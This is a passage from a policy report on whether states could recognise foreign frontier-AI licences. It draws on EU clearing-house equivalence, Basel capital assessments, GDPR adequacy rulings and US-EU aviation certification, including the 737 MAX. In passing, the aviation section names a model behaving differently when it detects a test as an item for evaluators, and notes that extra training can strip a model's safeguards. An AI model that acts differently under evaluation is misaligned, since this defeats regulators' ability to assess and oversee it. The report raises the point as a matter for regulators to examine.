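| Clients on opposite sides (100 bought, 60 sold) | 160 × $1,000 = $160,000 | 40 × $1,400 = $56,000 |
| Clients on the same side (160 bought) | 160 × $1,000 = $160,000 | 160 × $1,400 = $224,000 |
| Member's own account (40 bought, net) | 40 × $1,000 = $40,000 | 40 × $1,400 = $56,000 |

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016) settled the dispute. The European Commission found that, for client positions, gross collection made up for the shorter liquidation period, so the American rules were equivalent. It published no margin amounts. The figures above are invented, but they show that the finding depends on how evenly the clients' positions are split between the two sides. With these figures, the American rule collects at least as much as the EU rule only if the smaller side is at least a sixth of the larger.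 If nearly all the clients take the same side, the American clearing house holds less.

For members' own exchange-traded positions, nothing made up for the day missing from the American period, so the Commission accepted the American regime only for clearing houses that used a two-day period for those positions.

The Commission set two more conditions. The first concerned margin, which tends to fall in calm markets and jump in a crisis, when members can least afford to pay more. EU law requires clearing houses to dampen these swings by one of three methods, such as adding a 25% buffer that they can draw down when margin requirements rise sharply. American law had no specific rule, so the Commission asked for a measure equivalent to one of the three. The second condition was that each clearing house set aside enough money in advance to survive the default of the two members to which it was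 most exposed. American law required this only of clearing houses that were systemically important in several jurisdictions or had a more complex risk profile.

The Commission was less strict about liquidity, the cash that a clearing house can reach quickly. American law did not generally require clearing houses to have enough to cover two defaults, but it required procedures for meeting any shortfall. The Commission accepted those procedures as another way to achieve the same result, without quantifying the comparison. It also waived the margin conditions for certain farm contracts, which mostly serve American businesses and pose a negligible risk to the EU.

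The United States did not have to change its law to meet the EU's conditions, which applied to each clearing house's internal rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, approves those rules and can enforce them with penalties. ESMA then checks the rules before it recognises the clearing house. As a CFTC commissioner, Giancarlo (2016, *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*) welcomed the settlement because it avoided "unacceptable changes" to four decades of American margin policy.

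A host state could use the same approach for frontier AI. If an American licence covered only cyber risks, the host could accept it from developers whose internal safety rules also required pathogen tests, and Congress would not have to act. This works only if someone enforces the internal rules. A clearing house's rules become legally binding once the CFTC approves them, but a safety framework that a developer can rewrite at will would give the host state little assurance. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish a framework would help only if the American regulator could also make the developer follow it.

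The Commission's reasoning about the quality of American supervision was much less detailed. It described the CFTC's examinations, reports and powers to fine a clearing house or revoke its authorisation, and concluded that supervision was effective, but gave no figures for how often the agency used those powers. That may be acceptable for an experienced regulator that European officials already knew well. A new AI regulator would have no such reputation, and a host state would need to see how the regulator's evaluators had handled actual models.

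The process was also slow. ESMA delivered its technical advice in September 2013, and the Commission adopted the decision in March 2016. In between, the two sides had to agree on what the EU would get in return, because the EU law on clearing houses also requires the foreign country to have an effective system for recognising foreign clearing houses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts equivalence decision for CCPs in USA* reports that the deal they announced in February 2016 paired EU equivalence with American "substituted compliance", which lets a European clearing house meet some American requirements by following comparable EU rules.

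Even then, the decision covered only clearing houses under the CFTC. The European Commission dealt with those under the Securities and Exchange Commission almost five years later, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/85* (2021). A host state assessing American AI regulation would face a similar division between the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department.

### How the Basel Committee grades departures from its standards

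Banks need their own capital to absorb losses. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital, and its government lets it treat loans to small businesses as safer than the Basel standard allows. Under the national rule, it has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 10%. Under the Basel standard, it would have €105 billion and a ratio of about 9.5%, so the national rule makes the bank look stronger by about half a percentage point.

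The Basel Committee set up its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012 to find such departures and estimate their effects. Under the Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the state under review first assesses itself. Experts independent of that state then compare its rules with the standard line by line. One assessor flags anything that is not clearly compliant, and another removes differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team asks for data from a sample of banks, normally holding at least 60% of the relevant banking assets, and calculates how each remaining departure changes the banks' reported ratios.

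Assessors may also count a departure against a state when it does little harm today, if there is a reasonable chance that it will become significant within three years. For example, banks might later do more of the business to which a lenient rule applies.

Some requirements, such as those on how a bank governs its risk models, cannot be expressed as a ratio. For these, the team judges how many banks a departure affects, how much of the requirement is missing, and how the departure is likely to affect the quality of risk management. This judgement can lower the grade indicated by the numbers but cannot raise it.

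The handbook sets no numerical threshold at which a departure becomes material, so it offers no formula to copy for AI. An earlier edition, the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional Assessments Handbook*, treated any thresholds as guidelines that assessors could deviate from in exceptional cases.

The team grades each component of the standard and gives one overall grade. The grade is "compliant" if any departures have no impact on financial stability or fair competition between international banks, "largely compliant" if the impact is limited, "partially non-compliant" if it is significant, and "non-compliant" if it is severe. Until 2025 the Committee called the "partially non-compliant" grade "materially non-compliant".

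The Basel Committee published its grades for the EU and the United States on the same day in December 2014. The table combines the grades from *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, which covered the nine EU countries then on the Committee, and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*.

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
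| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU was fully compliant on more components than the United States but received a worse overall grade. It failed the component on the risk that the other party to a derivative will not pay, because EU law exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge that the standard imposed. The EU also departed from the standard in how banks could use their own models to rate loans to companies and governments. Under the earlier handbook, an overall grade could be at most one notch above the worst component, and both 2014 grades fit that rule. In the current edition, the rule is a "soft expectation".

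American departures had less effect. One arose because Congress had barred regulators from using credit ratings to set capital requirements for securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors). According to American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime*, American officials argued that their substitute was more conservative, and the Committee was inclined to agree. The other concerned market risk and materially affected the capital ratios of a few large banks. Reuters (2014) reported that the US received a better overall grade because the departures had a limited effect on stability and gave American banks no big competitive advantage.

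Basel assessors must not let strict rules in one area compensate for weak rules in another. The earlier handbook allowed an exception where the stricter rule fully and directly addressed the gap. The European Commission's decision on client margin was similar, since gross collection and a longer liquidation period both protect a clearing house against the same loss. A host state should apply a similar limit to AI. Storage rules and staff checks both reduce the chance that someone steals model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so tougher storage rules could partly make up for weaker staff checks, but not for a missing pathogen test.

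Basel assessors grade only the rules, which is a major limitation. They do not check whether banks follow the rules or whether supervisors enforce them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision separately. An AI grading scheme built this way could give the top grade to a state that had copied a good licensing law but hired no staff to administer it.

The handbook also allows assessors to include guidance that is binding in practice, but only if it is public, easily accessible and part of a clear legal hierarchy. The American AI framework might qualify as binding in practice, given what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it would not meet the requirement to be public while the administration keeps it secret.

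Basel grades work mainly through publicity and pressure from other supervisors. A grade does not itself give a country's banks the right to open abroad or force them to close foreign branches. Assessors count only rules finalised before a cut-off date, so governments have a reason to correct problems during the assessment. The Committee reported in 2014 that many of the states it had assessed had already amended their rules. A government can also use another country's grade as evidence for its own equivalence decision, but the grade does not replace that decision.

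The method is slow by the standards of AI. Each assessment takes about a year. The Basel Committee published its main revisions to risk-weighted assets between 2017 and 2020 and, according to its *RCAP* page, began in 2025 to assess how members had adopted them. The delay is tolerable for bank capital rules because lending changes slowly, but a grade for AI rules written in 2018 would be useless now.

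### Whether AI safety has a quantity to compare

A clearing house's margin and a bank's capital ratio are imperfect measures of safety, since a bank with a high ratio can still fail. Regulators find these measures useful because institutions calculate them in much the same way everywhere, so an assessor can work out how much a particular rule changes them.

AI safety has no equivalent agreed measure. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest candidate to compare across borders, but it measures only the size of a training run. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they will help a user do, and adding safeguards after training barely changes the figure.

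Test scores measure danger more directly, but scores from different tests are hard to compare. Suppose one regulator finds that 2% of attempts get past a model's safeguards after testers have worked on it for a day, and another finds 5% for a different model after specialists have worked on it for a month. Those results don't show which model is safer. In the margin example, a simple rule about how risk grows with time converted a one-day figure into a two-day figure, and clearing houses can check that rule against long records of prices. There is no agreed rule for how a tester's success grows with effort, and attackers may be more skilled than the testers.

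AI regulators also lack a common unit for different dangers. Basel assessors can combine several departures because they all affect the same ratio, but a regulator cannot meaningfully add a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities to its ability to help with pathogens. Expected harm, the probability of each kind of damage multiplied by its size, would in principle provide a common unit. But for catastrophes that have never happened, two competent regulators could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, far larger than any difference between their rules.

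Existing rules are of little help because none of the four obligations CSIS found in every text it compared sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

A host state can still judge outcomes without a numerical measure, as the European Commission did for clearing house liquidity and as Basel assessors do for governance. It could examine whether a home regulator learns of serious incidents quickly or has ever stopped a model's release. Such judgements are worth making, but outsiders cannot easily check them, and a government could use them to favour an ally with little risk of exposure. The most reliable comparisons available now are narrow ones, in which both regulators run the same test on the same version of a model and check whether their results match.

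## Judging foreign law by essential equivalence: GDPR adequacy

The EU has a stricter test for personal data than for finance, and judges enforce it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies may send personal data freely to a country that the European Commission has found protects it well enough. This finding is called an adequacy decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down two adequacy decisions on the United States, both times mainly because of what American intelligence agencies could do with the data, rather than how American companies handled it.

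Privacy has no agreed unit of measurement either, so the Commission and the Court have to compare laws and institutions. A state judging a foreign AI regime would have to do much the same.

### How the Commission decides under Article 45

Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to examine the foreign country's privacy rules, including those on passing data on to other countries, and its wider record on the rule of law and human rights. The Commission must also consider the country's international commitments and its laws on national security and officials' access to data. People must have effective remedies if someone misuses their data, and an independent authority must have the power to enforce the rules.

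The Commission negotiates with the foreign government while it gathers this information, and can press it for improvements. It then drafts a decision and requests an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The Commission does not have to follow the opinion, but, as in finance, a committee of member state representatives must approve the decision. A decision may cover only some sectors, as Canada's does.

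Afterwards, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection has declined, it can repeal, amend or suspend the decision, and must then consult the country about a remedy. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle* notes that the country has no legal means of challenging these measures. The article also argues that the Commission has less discretion here than in finance, probably because fundamental rights are at stake. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, personal data and access to an independent tribunal, and an adequacy decision that breaches the Charter is invalid.

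### Schrems I: company promises and state surveillance

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that US agencies were collecting data from large technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. The authority refused to investigate, because the Commission had decided in 2000 that American companies in a scheme called Safe Harbor gave adequate protection. An Irish court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

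Companies joined Safe Harbor by certifying that they followed a set of privacy principles. The principles did not bind the American government, and companies could set them aside where national security required it. In Schrems I (October 2015), the Court held that a national authority must examine a complaint like Schrems's even where an adequacy decision exists, but that only the Court can declare the decision invalid.

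The Court then held that the EU cannot demand identical protection from a foreign country, but that the country must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The country may use different means, provided they work in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine both the text of a country's rules and how the country applies them, and check periodically that its finding still holds.

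This reasoning led the Court to look beyond the commercial rules, because a company's promise to keep data private offers little protection if the law obliges the company to hand the data over. The Court found that legislation goes further than strictly necessary if it authorises the general storage of everyone's transferred data with no objective limit on the authorities' access to it, as the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court outside the EU, later summarised in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Europeans also had no legal way to see, correct or delete what the agencies held. The Court declared Safe Harbor invalid.

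### Schrems II: the limits of surveillance and the right to a remedy

The Commission approved a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. It had more detailed rules for companies, stronger enforcement by American regulators, and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice struck it down too, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2020), known as Schrems II.

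Much of the judgment concerns section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the US government can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme as a whole but not each target. EU law requires any measure that interferes with privacy to have a defined scope and minimum safeguards. The Court found, in a passage quoted by the civil liberties site Privacy SOS, that section 702 contained neither limits on the surveillance power nor guarantees for non-Americans. A presidential directive restrained the agencies somewhat but gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

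The ombudsperson did not fill this gap. According to Computer Weekly's *Schrems v Facebook*, the Court found no assurance that the ombudsperson was independent or could make decisions binding on the intelligence services. Both faults lay in the design of American law and institutions, so the Court did not need evidence that an agency had misused any particular European's data.

The judgment took effect with no grace period. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, terms written by the Commission in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. Many had already turned to these clauses after Schrems I, according to the legal blog Lawrope. Schrems II left the clauses valid but required the exporter to check whether foreign law allowed the recipient to keep its promise, and to stop sending data if it did not.

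That condition made surveillance a problem again. In May 2023, the Irish authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States under the clauses and ordered it to suspend them. The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision two months later, before Meta had to comply.

### How countries repair gaps

A country can close a gap with EU law without rewriting its own law for everyone. Before the EU's 2019 adequacy decision, Japan adopted supplementary rules that apply only to data from the EU. Japanese law at the time gave people no right to see or correct data that a company would delete within six months. The rules removed this exception for European data. They also extended the stronger protection for sensitive data to information on sexual orientation and trade union membership, and restricted onward transfers to other countries. Japan's privacy regulator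 can enforce the rules against Japanese companies. The government also set out in writing the limits on access by its police and security agencies, and created a way for Europeans to complain.

Japan later dropped the six-month exception from its general law, which extended the protection created for Europeans to Japanese people too. An AI regulator could use the same approach. If Australia required a pathogen test that Japanese licensing law did not, Japan's regulator could require the test of any developer that wanted to export a model to Australia. This would probably be easier than it is for data, because a Japanese company has to track which records came from Europe, while a developer would only have to test each version of a model once.

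The Commission can also find a country's law adequate but exclude an area where it falls short. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU, and in 2021 the Commission found its privacy law adequate. But the decision did not cover data sent for immigration control, because an English court had found a British exemption in that area unlawful.

The American gap was harder to close because the US government would not give up section 702. In October 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate and sets up a two-stage complaints process. The Commission's 2023 decision on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework relies on that order.

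A European who suspects American surveillance can complain to a national privacy regulator, which forwards the complaint to the United States. The complainant does not have to prove that an agency collected their data. A civil liberties officer in the US intelligence community investigates and can order a remedy. Either side can then take the case to the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department. Three judges from outside the government review the case, and a special advocate argues for the complainant's interests. Their ruling binds the agencies. The complainant learns only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, not which.

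| Arrangement | Redress against surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor (2000) | None | Invalid, October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield (2016) | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Invalid, July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework (2023) | A civil liberties officer, then the Data Protection Review Court | Upheld by the General Court, September 2025; appeal pending |

### The Latombe judgment

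Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the 2023 decision. The court, which sits below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, thinks the case may have failed more because the arguments were weak than because the framework is strong.

Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court depended on the executive. The attorney general appoints its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog on surveillance. Latombe regarded that board as part of the executive too. The General Court answered that the board must be bipartisan and its members cannot hold other government posts. After examining the rules on the judges' qualifications and supervision, it accepted that the review court was independent and impartial.

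Latombe argued that American agencies should need an independent body's authorisation before collecting European data in bulk. The General Court found no such requirement in Schrems II and considered a review after collection sufficient.

Latombe also objected that the United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's protection against important decisions made entirely by computer. The General Court found this difference acceptable because the GDPR itself would still apply in many cases, and American laws on credit, housing, employment and insurance covered most of the others. Some cases fell under neither, but the court thought them too few to matter. Foreign law can therefore be essentially equivalent even if it lacks a particular rule, provided other rules cover most of the same cases.

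EU Law Analysis (2025), an academic blog, finds that this reasoning contrasts sharply with Schrems I and II. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, responded similarly in *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), describing the new arrangement as almost identical in structure to the two that the Court of Justice rejected. That overstates the similarity, because the review court can bind the intelligence agencies, which the earlier ombudsperson could not. It is harder to say whether the review court is independent enough.

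The judgment is less reassuring than it looks because the General Court considered only whether the decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it in July 2023. Its review was limited in this way because Latombe had brought a direct action for annulment. Schrems's cases instead reached the Court of Justice from Irish courts, and in Schrems I the Court held that it must also take account of later events. The General Court could therefore rely on a bipartisan oversight board even though the board had lost most of its members by the time of the judgment.

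Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out four grounds. Two repeat the complaints about the judges' independence and about collection without prior authorisation. Another concerns the president's power to secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

The remaining ground could matter most to other regimes. The Charter requires a tribunal "previously established by law". An executive order and an attorney general's regulation created the review court. The General Court considered whether those texts contained adequate safeguards, not what kind of texts they were. If the Court of Justice rejects that approach, a country may need legislation to close a similar gap. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting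 Data Privacy Framework*).

### The loss of independent oversight in Washington

The oversight board advises on appointments and is supposed to review the complaints process every year. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members. This left a single Republican and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Fortune (2025) warned that a paralysed board would remove a central part of the framework.

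Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled that they should return to their posts, but a panel of the appeals court suspended that order. In July 2025 the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension, as reported in MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). The appeals judges then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member.

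The FTC, a consumer protection agency, enforces companies' promises under the framework. By law, the president could remove its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held this restriction unconstitutional because the FTC exercises executive power and the president must be able to control it.

The Commission's adequacy decision had cited that protection as evidence of the FTC's independence. The European Data Protection Board noted this in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a letter asking the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. Schrems went further in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). EU treaty law requires independent supervision of personal data, and the US constitution now forbids independent executive agencies, so he sees a conflict that will outlast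 the Trump administration. He asks for an orderly repeal with a transition period, to avoid the sudden "compliance cliff" that followed the earlier judgments.

US and EU officials say the framework is safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November 2026 that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and must do so. Most complaints are resolved by the company, an independent dispute body or an arbitrator before they reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Duball reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part by then.

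Greenstein has a reasonable point about daily operation, but the GDPR requires the Commission to look for an independent authority, and an agency can do its job well without being independent. The effect of *Slaughter* on the review court is less clear. The case concerned a limit Congress had placed on the president, whereas the review court's protections come from the executive's own rules. The executive may be free to restrain itself this way, but, as noyb notes, a president can overturn an executive order at any time.

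The oversight board's case was still unresolved in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) appeared. If the dismissed members lose, the next challenge to the framework will be stronger than Latombe's. Schrems's lawyers were already drafting a new challenge in August.

### Is the test fair?

Many American critics think the EU holds foreign countries to a standard that its own members do not have to meet. Kerry (2021), in *The oracle at Luxembourg*, observes that the Court of Justice used the Charter to judge American surveillance even though the EU has limited authority over its members' national security. EU privacy law generally does not apply when a French agency taps a cable itself, but the Court examines an American agency's powers in detail if that agency may obtain data that a company has sent from France.

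The criticism is right about data that a government collects directly, where the double standard remains. But a few months after *Schrems II*, the Court held in *La Quadrature du Net* that EU law applies when a member state orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data. That is roughly what section 702 does, so the Court treats Europeans and Americans more alike on this type of surveillance than the critics suggest.

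European states may also intercept data in bulk. In *Big Brother Watch* (May 2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed this in principle but required, among other safeguards, that an independent body authorise the interception at the outset. The case concerned an older British regime. The United Kingdom had already introduced approval by judicial commissioners in a 2016 law, which helped persuade the Commission to find British law adequate despite its extensive surveillance powers. Latombe's complaint about prior authorisation would therefore hold the United States to a standard that European states must also meet.

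The uneven treatment of foreign countries is harder to defend. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle* finds that the Commission has assessed some countries more rigorously than others, possibly for political reasons. It argues that economic interests clearly influenced the decisions on the United States and led the Commission to accept guarantees that were not always strict. The Court has corrected this only where someone has sued, and the most determined litigant has focused on the United States. A country with weaker safeguards and fewer well-known companies could keep its adequacy decision for years without a court reviewing it.

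The same history supports the case for court review. The Commission approved two arrangements that suited business, and the Court found that neither protected people's rights. After Schrems II, the United States placed new limits on its intelligence agencies and gave foreigners a complaints process with binding decisions. The Commission probably would not have obtained those changes without the judgment, since it had already accepted less. Still, the Court cannot stop the Commission from approving another inadequate arrangement, and Safe Harbor lasted 15 years before the Court invalidated it.

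### What a court would examine in an AI licence

Suppose a Canadian law lets the government recognise a foreign frontier AI licence only if the foreign regime gives essentially equivalent protection, and lets any resident challenge the recognition in court. An American regulator then licenses a model under the proposed MONITOR Act after excellent tests for cyber and pathogen risks. A Canadian judge who followed the Schrems cases would ask who can overrule the regulator, what security agencies can make the developer do, and what remedy an injured Canadian would have. The American licence could fail on any of these points even if nobody disputed the test results, and a country with poor testing might pass if its regulator were independent and its intelligence agencies tightly controlled.

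The regulator's independence would be especially difficult. All three bills before Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under the president's control, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not solve this by creating an independent commission. If Canada made independence an absolute condition, it would have to reject American licences no matter how good American testing became.

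Some security powers do affect safety, though. The director of the National Security Agency designates models under the current American framework. The agency also gathers intelligence, which undisclosed software vulnerabilities can help it do, so it might have reasons to keep a model's abilities secret or leave a flaw unreported. A host state that relied on the agency's findings would need to know whether the US government could order a developer to withhold test results from foreign regulators. By contrast, an agency's access to users' conversations is a serious privacy problem but has little bearing on whether a model can help make a pathogen.

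A recognition law for AI could make this distinction by specifying which security powers are relevant to recognition. Article 45 refers to national security in general terms, and the Court read it in light of the Charter's broad rights to privacy and a remedy. An AI law with similarly broad wording would let judges decide, perhaps years later, what recognition depends on.

Judges are also better equipped to compare legal safeguards than to compare laboratories. The General Court could assess the review court's independence largely by reading the rules on appointment and dismissal. To decide whether two weeks of testing would reveal a dangerous ability, a judge would need expert evidence about a model that the developer might replace before the trial. Latombe sued in 2023 and was still waiting for a final judgment more than three years later. A court could realistically review only the licensing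 regime. It would also have to consider changes since the original decision, because a three-year-old description of an AI regulator would be of little use.

Losing recognition could also be more disruptive for AI than for data. Companies that lost the Privacy Shield could try standard contractual clauses, but a developer's contract with its customers cannot replace a government's safety review. The developer would have to apply for the host state's own licence, and a state without evaluators could not assess the application properly. After an adverse judgment, that state would have to block the model or let people use it without a valid review.

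## Sharing the work of approval: aviation safety agreements

Aviation regulators share more of the work of approval than financial or privacy regulators do. A new American airliner needs a European certificate as well as an American one, but the European regulator reviews only part of the design and relies on its American counterpart for the rest. The US-EU Safety Agreement has governed this division of work since May 2011. It is probably the best existing template for sharing the review of a frontier AI model, but it was severely tested when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after both regulators had approved the design.

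### What each side accepts

The two regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under Article 4 of the treaty, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's approvals and its findings that a product complies with the rules, but does not thereby recognise the other's safety standards. The FAA therefore has to certify that an American aircraft bound for Europe meets EU requirements, including any that differ from American ones. If the agencies disagree about what a rule means, the agency whose rule it is makes the final decision, according to the *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the agencies' working manual for the agreement.

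Under an AI agreement of this kind, an American regulator would test a model against Canadian limits before the developer offered it in Canada. Canada would first have to write limits precise enough for a foreign official to apply, and few countries have done that for AI.

The parties extend acceptance to a field only when they agree that their standards, practices and procedures are "sufficiently compatible" (Article 5). This is a looser test than essential equivalence, and the regulators apply it themselves. Each agency first had to show the other that its system worked. Article 7 also allows each agency to take part in the other's internal quality audits and inspections. The FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* makes this participation a right and requires each agency to share the audit reports.

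The annex also determines which state is the home state. Each agency takes first applications only from companies in its own territory, so an American manufacturer that expects an easier review from EASA cannot apply there first. The same rule would make licence shopping harder in AI, though a software developer can move its legal home more easily than Boeing can move a factory.

Article 11 protects trade secrets. Unless the law requires disclosure, a government needs the owner's written consent to show restricted information to anyone other than its own employees. An AI agreement would need a more flexible rule, because many AI regulators will depend on outside specialists to test for pathogen or cyber risks. Under the aviation wording, a developer could keep those specialists from seeing the file by refusing consent.

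A joint oversight board manages the agreement. Each side has one vote and the board decides by consensus, so either side can block a change. Under Article 15, each side sets its own level of protection and can act immediately against a danger without waiting for the board, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. Separate articles cover suspension and termination.

### Three routes for one design

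Suppose an American manufacturer designs a new airliner and wants to sell it to European airlines. The FAA is the home regulator and EASA is the host. Before issuing its own certificate, EASA reviews selected parts of the design in a process called technical validation.

The FAA sends EASA a description of the aircraft, a list of its unusual features and an account of how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets each rule. EASA then writes a work plan setting out what it will examine, which can include novel technology, new methods of showing compliance, special conditions written for this aircraft, and subjects on EASA's published list of concerns. EASA staff need a reason and a manager's approval to read a test report themselves. They may fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the FAA's tests. The FAA checks everything outside the plan on EASA's behalf, then certifies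 that the aircraft meets the EU requirements.

The manufacturer can ask both agencies to start their reviews at the same time. The agencies may then agree on a single set of requirements, and EASA can do some of the FAA's checking if parts of the aircraft come from Europe.

Once the airliner is in service, the manufacturer moves a bracket in the cabin. If the FAA classes this as a minor change, EASA accepts it automatically, without an application. If the manufacturer later adds a model with no novel features to the certificate, EASA has to reissue its own certificate but does no technical review, a route called streamlined validation. If the manufacturer then replaces the cockpit's knobs with touch screens, EASA will probably want a work plan again.

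| Route | Typical use | The host's work | Limit on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repairs | None | No fee |
| Streamlined validation | New piston engines and unremarkable changes that need new paperwork | Issues a certificate without technical review | 8 working hours and 20 working days for a new design; 4 hours and 15 days for a change |
| Technical validation | New airliners, novel features | Reviews the subjects in the work plan | 25% of the work of a full certification |

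The home regulator decides which route applies. If EASA thinks the FAA has wrongly classed a change as routine, it must still process the change as routine and can raise the matter later. EASA also audits a sample of past cases, but may not use the results to question a certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. These rules save a lot of time, but they make the host regulator depend on the home regulator to notice what is new or dangerous.

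An AI agreement could use similar routes. A host might accept a corrected spelling error in a model's instructions, issue its own licence, without testing, for a smaller version of an approved model, and write a work plan for a new frontier model. Classifying changes would be much harder than in aviation. Aviation rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and an engineer can usually tell whether a change qualifies. In AI, a short round of extra training can remove a model's safeguards without obviously changing how it behaves in ordinary use.

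### Where the rules differ, and where the host wants to look

The agencies keep two kinds of list, which separate differences in the rules from doubts about how the other side will apply them.

A significant standards difference is a host state rule that an aircraft could fail while meeting the home state's minimum. To comply, the manufacturer may have to change the design or the manuals, run more tests or accept limits on how airlines use the aircraft. For example, EU rules require manufacturers to consider how hot brakes affect systems and structures in the landing gear bay. American rules cover these effects only in part. EASA can usually let the FAA check compliance with such a rule, because both agencies understand it well.

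A safety emphasis item is a subject that the host wants to examine for itself. It can arise even where the two sides' rules have the same wording. For example, both sides require a cockpit indicator for devices such as wing flaps. According to EASA's (2025) list for large American aircraft, the FAA accepts the position of the pilot's lever as the indication, while EASA wants a reading from the device itself. The lever alone would not show the pilot that the flaps had jammed.

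The agencies try to shorten these lists as they gain experience. Once EASA trusts the FAA to apply the EU interpretation of a rule, it can move the item to a second part of the list, where it no longer triggers a technical validation.

For AI, a standards difference might be a Japanese requirement to test a model's safeguards in Japanese. An American regulator could run that test if Japan supplied the questions. A safety emphasis item might be whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Two competent evaluators could read the same rule and disagree about what counts as evidence, so Japan would want its own specialists to look at that. If regulators published such lists, developers would also know in advance what a second regulator will ask for, which they can't learn from the American framework because it is secret.

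### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down unnecessarily.

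A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Reuters reported that the accidents killed all 346 people on board.

Regulators elsewhere grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. China acted on 11 March. EASA's order to foreign airlines followed on 12 March, according to *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), the EASA directive that later replaced it. The Safety Agreement had led EASA to rely on the FAA's approval, but EASA could still stop flights under it without the FAA's consent.

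On 11 March, an awkward time for the agreement's supporters, AviTrader's *Aerospace Pact Lowers Fees on U.S. Companies and Opens European Access* (2019) reported that the joint board had cut EASA's fees for validating American products to match the smaller amount of work it now did. The agencies introduced the fee cut and the present limits on EASA's hours after the MAX was approved, so neither explains what went wrong with it.

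EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) gives a more direct explanation. During the original validation, nobody had adequately identified MCAS to EASA as new or critical. EASA concentrated on features that had been identified that way, so it had little reason to examine MCAS. The agency has an interest in stressing what others failed to tell it, but an international review found much the same problem inside the FAA.

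### What the joint review found

The FAA commissioned that review itself. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

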